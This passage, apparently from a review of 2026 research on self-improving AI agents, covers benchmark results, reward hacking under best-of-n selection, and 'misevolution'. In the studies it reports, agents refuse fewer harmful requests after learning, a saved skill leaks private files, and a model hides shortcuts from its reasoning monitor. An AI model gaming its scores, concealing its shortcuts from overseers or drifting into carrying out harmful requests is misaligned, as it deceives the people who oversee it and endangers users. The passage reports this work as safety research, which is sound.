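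*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) runs a fast and a slow loop on one frozen model. The fast loop rewrites the task skill at every step. The slow loop revises the instructions for diagnosing failures and proposing edits, guided by the average gain of recent versions. Adding the slow loop raised accuracy on held-out tasks by 6.38 points on OfficeQA, 8.05 on SealQA and 1.92 on ALFWorld, where the model was already close to the maximum. On OfficeQA, evolving the skill under a fixed procedure had already raised accuracy by about 17 points over using no skill.

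### Grading scales

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) points out that people who build software agents now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for loops that leave the model's weights unchanged. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* proposes separating the term's meanings with a scale modelled on the automation levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who or what makes the changes |
|---|---|
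| 1. Manual | People make every change |
| 2. Assisted | The system suggests changes, and people check and apply them |
| 3. Programmatic | The system proposes, applies and checks changes by a fixed procedure |
| 4. Bounded recursive | The system also rewrites that procedure, within a limited domain |
| 5. General recursive | The system does this across a broad and changing range of tasks |

The DGM falls between levels 3 and 4. Each agent edits the code that will make the next edit, but the diagnosis and the choice of parent follow fixed rules. *Hyperagents*, *Skill∞* and *MetaSkill-Evolve* fit level 4, and Promptbreeder arguably does too, because its mutation-prompts evolve. None of these systems reaches level 5.

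The scale mostly describes what a system is allowed to change, so a higher level doesn't mean better results. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) instead ranks systems by which component changes, and assigns each a risk level. It rates revising an answer as low risk, changing the weights as high, and changing the improver as high to very high. These ratings are one person's judgement, from a proposal without experiments.

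### Whether such loops speed up or level off

Self-improvement could compound because a better improver makes bigger improvements, including to itself. This works only if the improver gets better faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first round adds 5 points to a score. If each later round adds 20% more than the one before, the total gain passes 80 points after eight rounds. If each adds 20% less, the total gain never reaches 25 points, even though the improver may still be getting better.

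Several results fit the first half of the argument, that improvers can improve. The DGM kept progressing after a version whose improver stayed fixed had slowed. About 51% of the agents the DGM produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% of those from the fixed-improver version. The *Hyperagents* transfer test is the most direct evidence, because only the improver differed.

The one direct test of whether improvements compound was inconclusive. *Hyperagents* ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, starting either from the evolved agents or from scratch. The median scores were 0.640 from the evolved agents and 0.610 from scratch, a difference that could easily be chance. By the end, the evolved agents' head start in improving had almost disappeared.

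Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, set out the case for levelling off. If a score can't exceed 1, then

> sum of all future gains ≤ 1 − current score

so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. This is true of every benchmark, however capable the agent becomes, so a flattening curve says little by itself. Their more interesting claim is about the model. They assume that a frozen model has a highest level of quality it can reach with any harness it could build. Rewriting the harness can bring the agent closer to that ceiling, perhaps at an increasing rate for a while, but only a change to the model can raise it.

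They give the example of an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and then reuses it. The script lets the agent check fixes that it couldn't check before, even though its weights haven't changed. They therefore argue that safety audits should follow changes to the harness as well as to the model. They also cite work by Xue and Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process while working. This approach did better than fixed procedures with a strong model but worse with a medium one, as one would expect if the model's ability limits how well the process works.

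The ceiling is still an assumption, and nobody knows how far below it current agents are. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would help, but they haven't run it. They would keep the model fixed, add abilities to the harness one at a time, and measure both the gain per round and how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many tries.

A fixed evaluator also limits improvement, because once the agents pass every test, the loop can no longer tell which are better. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues try to remove this limit by evolving the evaluators along with the agents. In *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026), the team calls the work preliminary and says that longer searches are needed to see how far it can go. Evolving the evaluators also removes a safeguard that the other systems kept, because the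 evaluators can get worse.

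## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and last

Most results come from researchers who tested their own method on one benchmark, usually with the tasks in a single order. In 2026, several groups ran different methods under the same conditions or reran published methods under harder ones. The gains were often smaller, and some disappeared when the tasks or their order changed.

### Practising on easy games and playing harder ones

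*S³Gym* has an easy version of seven text-based games for practice and a stricter version for evaluation.

| Game | Practice | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, predicting the positions of pieces | 12 pieces | 22 pieces |
| Minesweeper | Two extra lives | The first mine ends the game |
| Nullify, combining numbers to reach zero | Expressions built in 3 to 7 steps | Expressions built in 5 to 10 steps |
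| Plants-vs-Zombies | 3 × 7 battlefield | 5 × 6 battlefield |
| Snake | Collisions have no effect | A collision ends the game |
| Tetris | 10 × 10 board | 8 × 8 board |
| Trust Evolution, choosing to cooperate or cheat | Mostly easier opponents | All opponents equally likely |

The agent estimates how many points each move will earn. It sees what happens in the game, but the researchers hide the true score. The agent can then learn from its practice games by keeping the full history in its context, replacing the history with a written summary of advice, or training on the moves it rated highly.

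Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, tried histories and summaries. Each played 30 practice games and was evaluated at the start and after every third game. The main measure of gain is the area between the evaluation scores and the starting score:

> gain = ∫ max(0, *y*(*x*) − *y*(0)) d*x*,  from *x* = 0 to 30

Here *y*(*x*) is the score after *x* practice games. Drops below the starting score count as zero, so random variation would produce a positive gain even for an agent that had learned nothing. Such variation is likely because each evaluation has only three games.

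The results for Plants-vs-Zombies show how misleading the measure can be.

| Model | Gain, history | Gain, summary | Average score, history | Average score, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 239 | 20.7 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 548 | 33 | 44.0 | 33.5 |

Gemini's gain was ten times as large with summaries, but its average score was almost the same, so the summary run must have started from a lower score. Neither run had any experience to draw on at the start, so that difference was probably luck. GPT-5.5 did worse with summaries, though by much less than one would expect from the gain figures.

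After adjusting for the starting score, summaries gave the larger gain in 25 of the 49 pairs of model and game and histories in 21, with three ties. Summaries did best in Tetris, where they gave the larger gain in five of seven comparisons. One model's advice there was to look at the next block and keep the surface low, which applies to any board. The advice in GPT-5.5's Plants-vs-Zombies summary, to build defences early, was sensible but too general to help with a particular attack.

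Training had more extreme effects. Qwen3 8B rose from 0 to a peak of 30 in Trust Evolution and stayed above its starting score at 18 of 19 later checkpoints. In Plants-vs-Zombies it fell from 23 to 6 after the first round of training and scored exactly 6 every time after that, which suggests it had settled into one way of playing. It never scored in Minesweeper, Nullify or Tetris, and its gains in chess and Snake were small or temporary.

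The models correctly estimated whether their own moves would earn points 50% of the time in chess and 88% of the time in Snake and Plants-vs-Zombies. The higher figures are partly due to how many moves earn nothing, which makes "no points" a safe guess. The accuracy of these estimates had almost no correlation with the gain at the next evaluation (−0.01), but each evaluation covered only three games, so noise could hide a moderate relationship.

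### Higher scores without better play

Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, looked at individual moves to find out what agents had learned. They tested Reflexion, the skill-writing agent Voyager and the Darwin Gödel Machine on Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. All three used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After the agents had learned from their games, the researchers froze them and tested them on fixed positions for which a program could list the good moves.

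With Reflexion, the share of good moves on positions from real games rose from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3%, but only because the agent made fewer illegal moves. Without notes, about half of its moves had been on occupied points. Among its legal moves, the share of good ones did not improve in any of 12 tests.

Voyager learned to make four in a row with both ends open, which normally wins on the next move. It did this in all 20 test games, compared with none before, but never played the winning stone. The script that chose between its skills returned a blocking move before it checked for the winning one. The games followed only four different sequences of moves, so the 20 failures were repeats of one bug.

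The Darwin Gödel Machine did improve, and its third version found good moves in about 70% of the 1,756 positions, up from 48.7% for the original. It gained 522 positions where the original had failed and lost 139 where the original had succeeded. It also took all 19 of its chances to win in one move. Later versions lost more positions than they gained, and the last found good moves in 63.0%. Meanwhile, the score that guided the search more than doubled, from 150 for the first new version to 313 for the last.

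### Turning saved experience off

An agent's scores can rise over time simply because the later tasks are easier. A better test compares the same agent on the same tasks with and without what it has saved. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for personal assistants, using 204 episodes in 26 scenarios. Each episode starts a new session, so experience can carry over only through saved notes, skills, files or session records.

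With an agent framework called Hermes, saved experience raised the average scores of all seven models, by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 gained the most:

| Ability | Without saved experience | With saved experience |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts and preferences | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Repeating a procedure | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Looking up stored information when needed | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Replacing outdated information | 0.46 | 0.80 |

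Large gains on facts and updates are unsurprising, because the later prompts leave out information the agent needs, and without its memory it has to guess. These results show that the memory works, but not that the agent has become more skilled. Repeating a procedure is closer to a skill, and gains there ranged from 0.03 to 0.19.

The effect of saved experience also depended on the framework. With the same model, saved experience lowered the average score of another framework, Agent-Zero, by 0.08. Xue and colleagues' improved version of Hermes gained 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the original, but they don't treat this as a stable improvement because repeated runs varied by more than the difference between the two.

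*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents improve more by writing down skills than by just remembering earlier tasks. It used sequences of 100 tasks in each of five fields, ordered roughly from easy to hard, and gave agents feedback after every task. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, agents scored higher when they worked through the tasks in sequence than when they started each one afresh.

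They then tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare. The models averaged 0.469 when they started every task afresh and 0.585 when they kept earlier tasks and feedback in context. When they also maintained a library of written skills, the average did not improve further (0.582).

Skills raised scores in five of six comparisons on tasks with one exact answer, but lowered them in five of six on open-ended tasks, perhaps because the agents stuck too closely to earlier solutions. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) also reports that learned skills can hurt performance on open-ended tasks. The best method in that benchmark closed only about 45% of the gap between scores without skills and scores with human-written skills.

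A large skill library doesn't show that an agent has learned. In Guan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Many of the skills were too specific to one task to help with others.

### The order of the tasks

An agent with a memory may also depend on getting its tasks in a helpful order. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) retested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory on WebArena's 812 web tasks. They used GPT-5 mini, ran each experiment three times, and gave the agents the benchmark's score for each attempt.

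Without memory, the agent completed 54.8% of the tasks. With ReasoningBank, it completed 56.3% when the tasks were in their usual order, a difference that could be due to chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent with ReasoningBank averaged 4.5 points below the agent with no memory. The agents relied on the benchmarks' graders rather than their own judgment of success, but the graders had bugs and sometimes marked correct work as wrong, which led the agents to save false lessons.

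The usual task order seems to put easier tasks first. In two of the task groups that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory succeeded about 75% of the time at the start and less than 40% after task 150. This order lets an agent collect lessons from its successes on easy tasks before it meets the hard ones, but real users won't arrange their requests this way.

Memory also seemed to make results less predictable. On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The spread grew in 17 of 24 such comparisons across three benchmarks. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but an increase is plausible because a chance success or failure on an early task affects the lessons the agent stores and therefore its later attempts.

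Starting with easy tasks doesn't always improve performance. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave agents seven tutorial mazes before the maze that counted. The tutorials lowered the scores of agents built on GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the tutorials helped at one level of reasoning effort and had small, mixed effects at a higher one.

### Failures that teach the wrong lesson

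Ye and colleagues read the stored lessons to find out what had gone wrong. One task on a shopping site asked for something to relieve jaw clenching, meaning a product such as a mouth guard. The agent advised the user to see a dentist and failed the task. It then saved a lesson to gather details about the patient before giving medical advice, which didn't help with shopping tasks.

In another case, a map site sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, and the agent saved the method. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula in later tasks instead of the site's route finder.

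Ye and colleagues then gave the lesson-writing model more information, including the grading criteria, error messages and the kinds of action the agent could take. In one shuffled order, this raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% the agent scored without memory.

*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, studied agents that meet each task only once. ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, had done well on AppWorld, where the same apps recur. ACE-style learning brought no consistent improvement on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied test of tool use.

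The experiment didn't show why, so Hu built an automated process to audit 74 tasks that agents often failed, using the benchmark's internal files and records of the attempts. All 74 reports found problems with the benchmark, and only 35 also found evidence of a fault by the agent. Hu chose tasks with many failures, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common faulty tasks are in Toolathlon as a whole. But they show that an agent may not be able to tell from a failed score what to learn. If the grader is wrong, an agent that looks for its own mistake may invent one and save a lesson about it.

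Hu also tested whether the part of ACE that writes lessons could improve with experience. Neither of the two versions with their own lasting memory reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld. With a smaller model, one of them produced a much longer playbook and did worse.

### Bad skills in a growing library

A false lesson can also affect the lessons an agent writes later. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent work through 50 command-line tasks five times. After each round, a model wrote new skills from the agent's attempts, with the existing skills in its context. One version of the skill library included every new skill, and another included only those that passed a set of checks.

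| Round | Skills, unchecked | Tasks solved | Skills, checked | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

In one example, the agent saved a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a system that tracks changes to code. A round later, the model used it to write two more skills. Deleting the original left the other two in place, and the agent kept failing on Git tasks.

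Deleting the eight skills that the researchers identified as harmful raised the final score from 50% to only 52%. Also deleting everything written under their influence raised it to about 57%. Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but restoring a saved copy of the round-three library would have undone it, if someone had known that round three was the best. The length of the library may also explain part of the decline, because removing eight skills still left 171 in the agent's prompt.

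A skill could enter the checked library only if it had the right format, passed a model's review for invented or contradictory advice, and did not lower performance on 14 separate tasks. A program then added the remaining skills one at a time and kept each only if the group did better with it. Removing the test on separate tasks lowered the final score by 10 points, removing the group test lowered it by 8, and removing the model's review lowered it by 4. Measured results were therefore a better filter than the model's review.

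The 72% probably overestimates the score on new tasks, because the skills came from the same 50 tasks. On 25 tasks kept out of the process, the checked library raised the score from 32% to 44%, or three more tasks. The fall in the unchecked library's score is uncertain too, since each score has a 95% interval about 30 points wide. On a different set of short command-line tasks, even the unchecked library raised the score from 57.5% to 65.5%, while the checked one reached 69.0%.

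### Optimising the same agent twice

People who run agents will want to improve them again as new tasks arrive. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested this with GEPA, Meta Harness (which edits an agent's code) and RELAI-VCL (their company's method). Each method had 200 rollouts to improve a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard command-line tasks. They then added 10 new tasks, tested the agents, and gave each method another 200 rollouts on all 22 tasks.

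| Agent | First 12 tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22 tasks | All 22, after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

The paper reports a separate figure for the new tasks only for RELAI-VCL. The other figures can be calculated from the paper's totals if both totals include the same results on the first 12 tasks.

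GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round. Most of the additions were lessons about particular tasks, which didn't help with new ones. Meta Harness made general repairs, such as better detection of when a command has finished, and did at least as well as RELAI-VCL on the new tasks, but its second round made the agent worse. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks something the agent could already do. It was the only method that did better than the original agent on new tasks and then improved again.

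The evidence for a lasting difference is weak. Each agent tried each task twice, so the result of one attempt changes the combined score on all 22 tasks by 2.3 points. GEPA's drop below the original agent is a difference of one attempt, and RELAI-VCL's improvement in the second round is a difference of two.

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, use more tasks and save a copy of the agent at each stage. They test these copies on unseen tasks of the same kind, on tasks from other subjects, and on old tasks to measure what the agent has forgotten:

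> forgetting = max(0, original agent's score on old tasks − updated agent's score on them)

One study compared ACE with TF-GRPO, which learns from groups of attempts, and AHE, which edits the whole harness. After learning from 80 command-line and exam tasks, only AHE improved on the validation tasks, on unseen tasks of the same kind and on other subjects. Some agents did well halfway through but got worse later, so testing only the final version would miss their best performance.

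### What a sound test needs

A sound test needs to compare the agent with a version that has its saved experience turned off but uses the same amount of computation. To show that written lessons help, the test also needs a version that keeps its past attempts but writes no lessons, as in ContinualSkillBench. Researchers can also delete or corrupt a single saved entry and measure whether the agent's behaviour changes. Xue and colleagues suggest this because a log can show that an agent read a note but not that the note helped.

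The test also needs enough tasks. Suppose an agent solves about half its tasks, and a researcher compares one run with memory and one without. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks in each run has to be roughly

> *n* = 0.5 × (2.8/*d*)²

Reliably detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 1,570 tasks, while 50 tasks are enough to detect only gains of about 28 points or more. Comparing the two runs task by task can reduce the number of tasks needed. But repeated runs are still necessary, because each run builds a different memory. Ye and colleagues recommend several complete runs with the tasks in random orders.

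The tasks need checking, since a broken grader affects both the final score and the lessons the agent learns. Ye and colleagues suggest starting with clearly specified tasks and then moving to vague ones, to estimate how badly the agent might do in real use.

Tests should also be closer to real work. Wang and colleagues point out that most optimisers rely on being able to rerun a task many times and get a reliable score each time. An agent at work often has only one record of a failure, incomplete information about the cause, and no way to repeat the task to test a fix. Its failures also tend to involve the same tools and data, whereas benchmark tasks often have little in common. Wang and colleagues call for tests with these limits and many more than two rounds of improvement.

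## When the score rises but the behaviour gets worse

Even a careful test measures only part of what people want from an agent. If a self-improvement loop keeps every change that raises the score, the agent may come to score higher without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent may also get better at the job but worse at something the test doesn't measure, such as refusing dangerous requests.

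### Picking the best attempt by an imperfect score

The simplest loop makes *n* attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that

> score = true quality + error

and that the two parts vary independently, each following a bell curve. True quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the error averages zero with the same standard deviation. The table shows the winner's averages.

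| Attempts | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 22.9 |

More attempts produce a better winner, but half of the winner's apparent advantage is scoring error. If the error's standard deviation were 20, four-fifths of the advantage would be error. When the error is due to luck, as in the loops that Hu and Tang analysed, scoring the winner again on fresh tests removes the bias.

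Scoring an attempt again doesn't help if the error comes from a trick that works every time. Suppose 1% of attempts are worthless but fool the grader into giving them 100. The rest have true values spread evenly from 0 to 90, and the grader scores them correctly.

| Attempts | Chance that a trick wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 46 | 45 |
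| 10 | 10% | 84 | 74 |
| 50 | 39% | 93 | 53 |
| 100 | 63% | 96 | 33 |

Picking the highest-scoring of ten attempts mostly yields better work, but picking from a hundred mostly yields attempts that use a trick to raise the score, so the score keeps rising while true quality falls. If the agent then learns from the selected attempts, the problem gets worse, because the trick becomes more common in the next round.

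In practice, optimisation loops often raise the score without improving performance on the real task. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Weco AI that compared the scores agents were optimising with their performance on the real task. On KernelBench, where agents speed up programs for graphics chips, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the score without a real gain. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the figure was 46.8%. Some of these cases may be due to luck or overfitting rather than agents gaming the score.

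*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That helps, but a long search can still find a rare trick. If 0.1% of attempts were tricks, a search of 1,000 attempts would select one 63% of the time.

### When the author and the judge make the same mistake

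A loop can drift this way without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge for five rounds of feedback and rewriting on 23 college application essays. Three people also rated each version using the judge's scoring guide, without seeing the other versions.

The judge's ratings rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. When GPT-3.5 rated each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflated ratings therefore came from the loop, not simply from using a model as the judge.

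The gap was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of past rounds. It was statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers, but with only 23 essays per setting, the experiment could have missed a smaller gap. Pan and colleagues think that two copies of a model with the same history misread the scoring guide in the same way. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and their human ratings rose with each revision. Both models are old, but using a judge that hasn't seen the conversation is still an easy precaution.

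### Harm that the score leaves out

Sometimes the score is accurate but incomplete. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) optimised models to win over simulated audiences in three tasks, including selling products and attracting attention on social media. Small gains in the score came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation and harmful rhetoric. Real people also found the product descriptions more persuasive, so the models had improved at what the score measured. Pan and colleagues mention another team's similar result, in which repeatedly rewriting tweets to get more engagement also made them more toxic.

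Feedback from the outside world can reward worse behaviour, though it is otherwise more reliable than a model's opinion of itself. A sale, for example, is evidence that a description persuaded someone, but not that the description was true. Unscored qualities don't always get worse, though. The optimised prompts that Han and Kim tested did not harm citations once the responses had enough room to finish.

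### Agents that became less safe as they learned

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that changes an agent in unintended and harmful ways. They tested agents before and after the agents improved themselves on ordinary tasks. The table shows three of the cases. The figures for SEAgent come from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

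| What changed | Agent | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | SEAgent, trained on computer tasks it set itself | Risky tasks completed unsafely | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, using Qwen3-Coder-480B, after three rounds of software tasks | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | The same agent | Harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |
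| Workflow | AFlow, using Qwen2.5-72B, after 20 rounds of programming tasks | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | The same agent | Harmful coding requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% |

AFlow's new, harmless-looking workflow had the model write three answers and then choose the best one. The model tended to prefer detailed answers, so it could pick working malicious code over a harmless imitation. SE-Agent's refusals fell by more than its harmful successes rose, because it neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of its later attempts.

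The evidence on tools shows that agents often make insecure ones, but not that the agents got worse. In 25 test cases, an agent made a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then faced a similar job that needed more care, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents handled the second job unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases, but there was no comparison from before they built the tools. In another test, agents rarely rejected public code in which the researchers had hidden malicious instructions, but this tested their response to an attack rather than a side effect of learning.

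An agent can also learn from its memory to please whoever rates it. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a bad action had received good feedback, such as giving refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. With these memories, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in about 72% of cases on average, compared with none without them. In a simulated run of 100 customer conversations, the agent stayed about as safe as before until it received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, after which its safety fell sharply. This was one run with ten test questions, but it suggests that a single misleading reward can be enough to make an agent unsafe.

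### Later tests of misevolution

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the memory result more widely. They used Agent Workflow Memory to give seven models lessons drawn only from harmless tasks, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. The rate rose in all 21 comparisons across three sets of tests.

They also ran ReasoningBank and checked whether a longer prompt alone could explain the effect. The table shows the share of harmful web-browsing requests that succeeded.

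| Model | Before learning | With learned lessons | With a longer prompt but no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

So the content of the lessons, rather than their length, made the agent less safe. The lessons explained how to complete tasks but not when to stop, and giving the agent more of them made it less safe still. But in some cases the agent had only become more competent. On household tasks, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe responses, depending on the model, happened mainly because a lesson had corrected the format of the agent's output. Without that correction, formatting errors would have made the agent fail at the harmful task, as they had at harmless ones.

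*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-improving agent with an otherwise identical one that couldn't change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to email, calendars, and health and financial records, and ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The self-improving agents could change their instructions, their memory, or their tools and skills. One wrote a tool that removed private details only if asked, though it should have removed them by default.

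The self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 final safety tests, and the fixed agents failed none. But the researchers searched for tests that the fixed agents passed and the self-improving ones failed, which greatly exaggerates the difference. Across all the test versions tried in the search, the self-improving agents failed 32% and the fixed agents 24%. Even these figures may be biased, because the search kept revising tests to bring out failures in the self-improving agents. In the final tests, the self-improving agents also completed more tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%, so someone tracking only task completion would have seen an improvement.

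### What an agent's own explanation is worth

People could look for these problems by reading an agent's reasoning, its reflections or its explanations for changing its code. This works only if the text matches what the agent is doing, and training can make the two differ.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. In a similar run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model discussed its shortcuts about as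 often as before.

If these figures all describe the same kind of shortcut, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was cheating less. This was a small run that Google didn't use for a released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other training.

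A self-improvement loop that scores an agent's notes can put similar pressure on them. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* gave a reflection the same reward as the retry that followed it. This favours reflections that help the retry, whether or not they describe the failure correctly. Anthropic says it treats models' reasoning transcripts cautiously because they may not faithfully reflect the models' actual reasoning.

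Reasoning traces can still be useful evidence. Das and colleagues built a monitor that looked for unresolved risks in Kimi K2.5's reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful responses when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when the agent had changed its tools or skills. A tool can contain a fault that never appears in the agent's reasoning. The monitor also needs the full reasoning, which some companies hide.

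### Safeguards

One precaution is to keep the evaluator outside the loop, where the agent can't read or change it. Some evidence supports this. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents defeated a check more often when they could see its code, and GPT-3.5 rated essays more accurately when it hadn't seen the conversation that produced them. Separation doesn't fix a flawed score, though, because an agent can still find a loophole by trial and error.

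Tests that the loop never uses can reveal a trick that works only on the loop's own tests. The Weco AI researchers found false gains by comparing results on the two kinds of test. The held-back tests have to cover both ability and safety, because agents in several of these experiments became less safe as they became more capable.

The strongest evidence for reviewing changes comes from an automated reviewer. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save skills from their work. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. When somebody asks for the standard setup much later, the agent leaks the files again. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of those combinations later caused harm during harmless tasks in a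 new session.

Their safeguard, SafeEvolve, has a model read each new skill and its history and mark any unsafe passages. A second step can delete or narrow those passages but can't add anything. The program also ranks skills by usefulness and risk when the agent needs one, and retires those linked to harm. This cut the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also made the agents less useful in those sessions, so Mao and colleagues built a version that tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks and puts the original in a reversible quarantine if the repair fails. That version cut harm by 16 percentage points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent. The experiment gave agents malicious tasks, so it doesn't show whether SafeEvolve would stop the slower decline that Zhao and colleagues found with harmless ones. None of these studies tested how well people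 would do the reviewing.

Keeping earlier versions matters because repairs often work only partly. Shao and colleagues tried several:

| Repair | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety training for a model that had trained itself | Safe responses | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Telling SE-Agent to treat memories as references, not rules | Harmful requests carried out | 20.6% | 13.1% |
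| Telling AFlow's choosing step to consider safety | Harmful requests carried out | 83.1% | 77.5% |

None of these agents became as safe as it had been before it started learning. Restoring an old copy of an agent would undo the damage but also erase everything it had learned since. Shao and colleagues also proposed scanning new tools for faults and checking them again before each reuse, but didn't test this.

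Saved versions are most useful if someone also checks safety after each round. Zhao and colleagues measured safety every 20 steps and found that most of the decline came early, with no recovery later. But the customer-service agent seemed safe for half its run and then failed suddenly, so a few good early results don't show that an agent will stay safe. These researchers used the checks only to record the decline, so their experiments don't show how much harm rolling back after a failed check would prevent.

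As a safeguard, Zhao and colleagues saved examples of the agent refusing harmful requests. The agent then carried out fewer harmful requests, but it also completed fewer harmless tasks. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, it is an open question whether a self-improvement loop can stay safe without any human input.

### Whether written lessons are easier to oversee than weights

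The case for written lessons is that people can read and delete them one at a time. SafeEvolve relies on this to remove a single unsafe step from a useful skill. By contrast, Shao and colleagues knew that self-training had made a model less safe, but its training data contained nothing openly harmful, so they had no faulty example to remove. Extra safety training recovered only about three points.

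But a reviewer can read a lesson and still fail to predict its effects. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, each lesson came from a harmless task and would probably have passed a review. The harm came from how the agent used the lessons in other situations, and it grew as the agent retrieved more of them. AFlow's workflow looked harmless too. Reviewers may also struggle to keep up with a library of hundreds of entries. Shang and colleagues found that deleting one bad entry leaves behind any others that the agent wrote under its influence.

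Written lessons are therefore easier to undo than changed weights, but not necessarily easier to approve. A reviewer can catch a false formula or a command that leaks files by reading the lesson, but has to test the agent's behaviour to detect a gradual shift towards acting instead of refusing, as with changed weights. None of these studies compared how well reviewers judged the same lesson in both forms.
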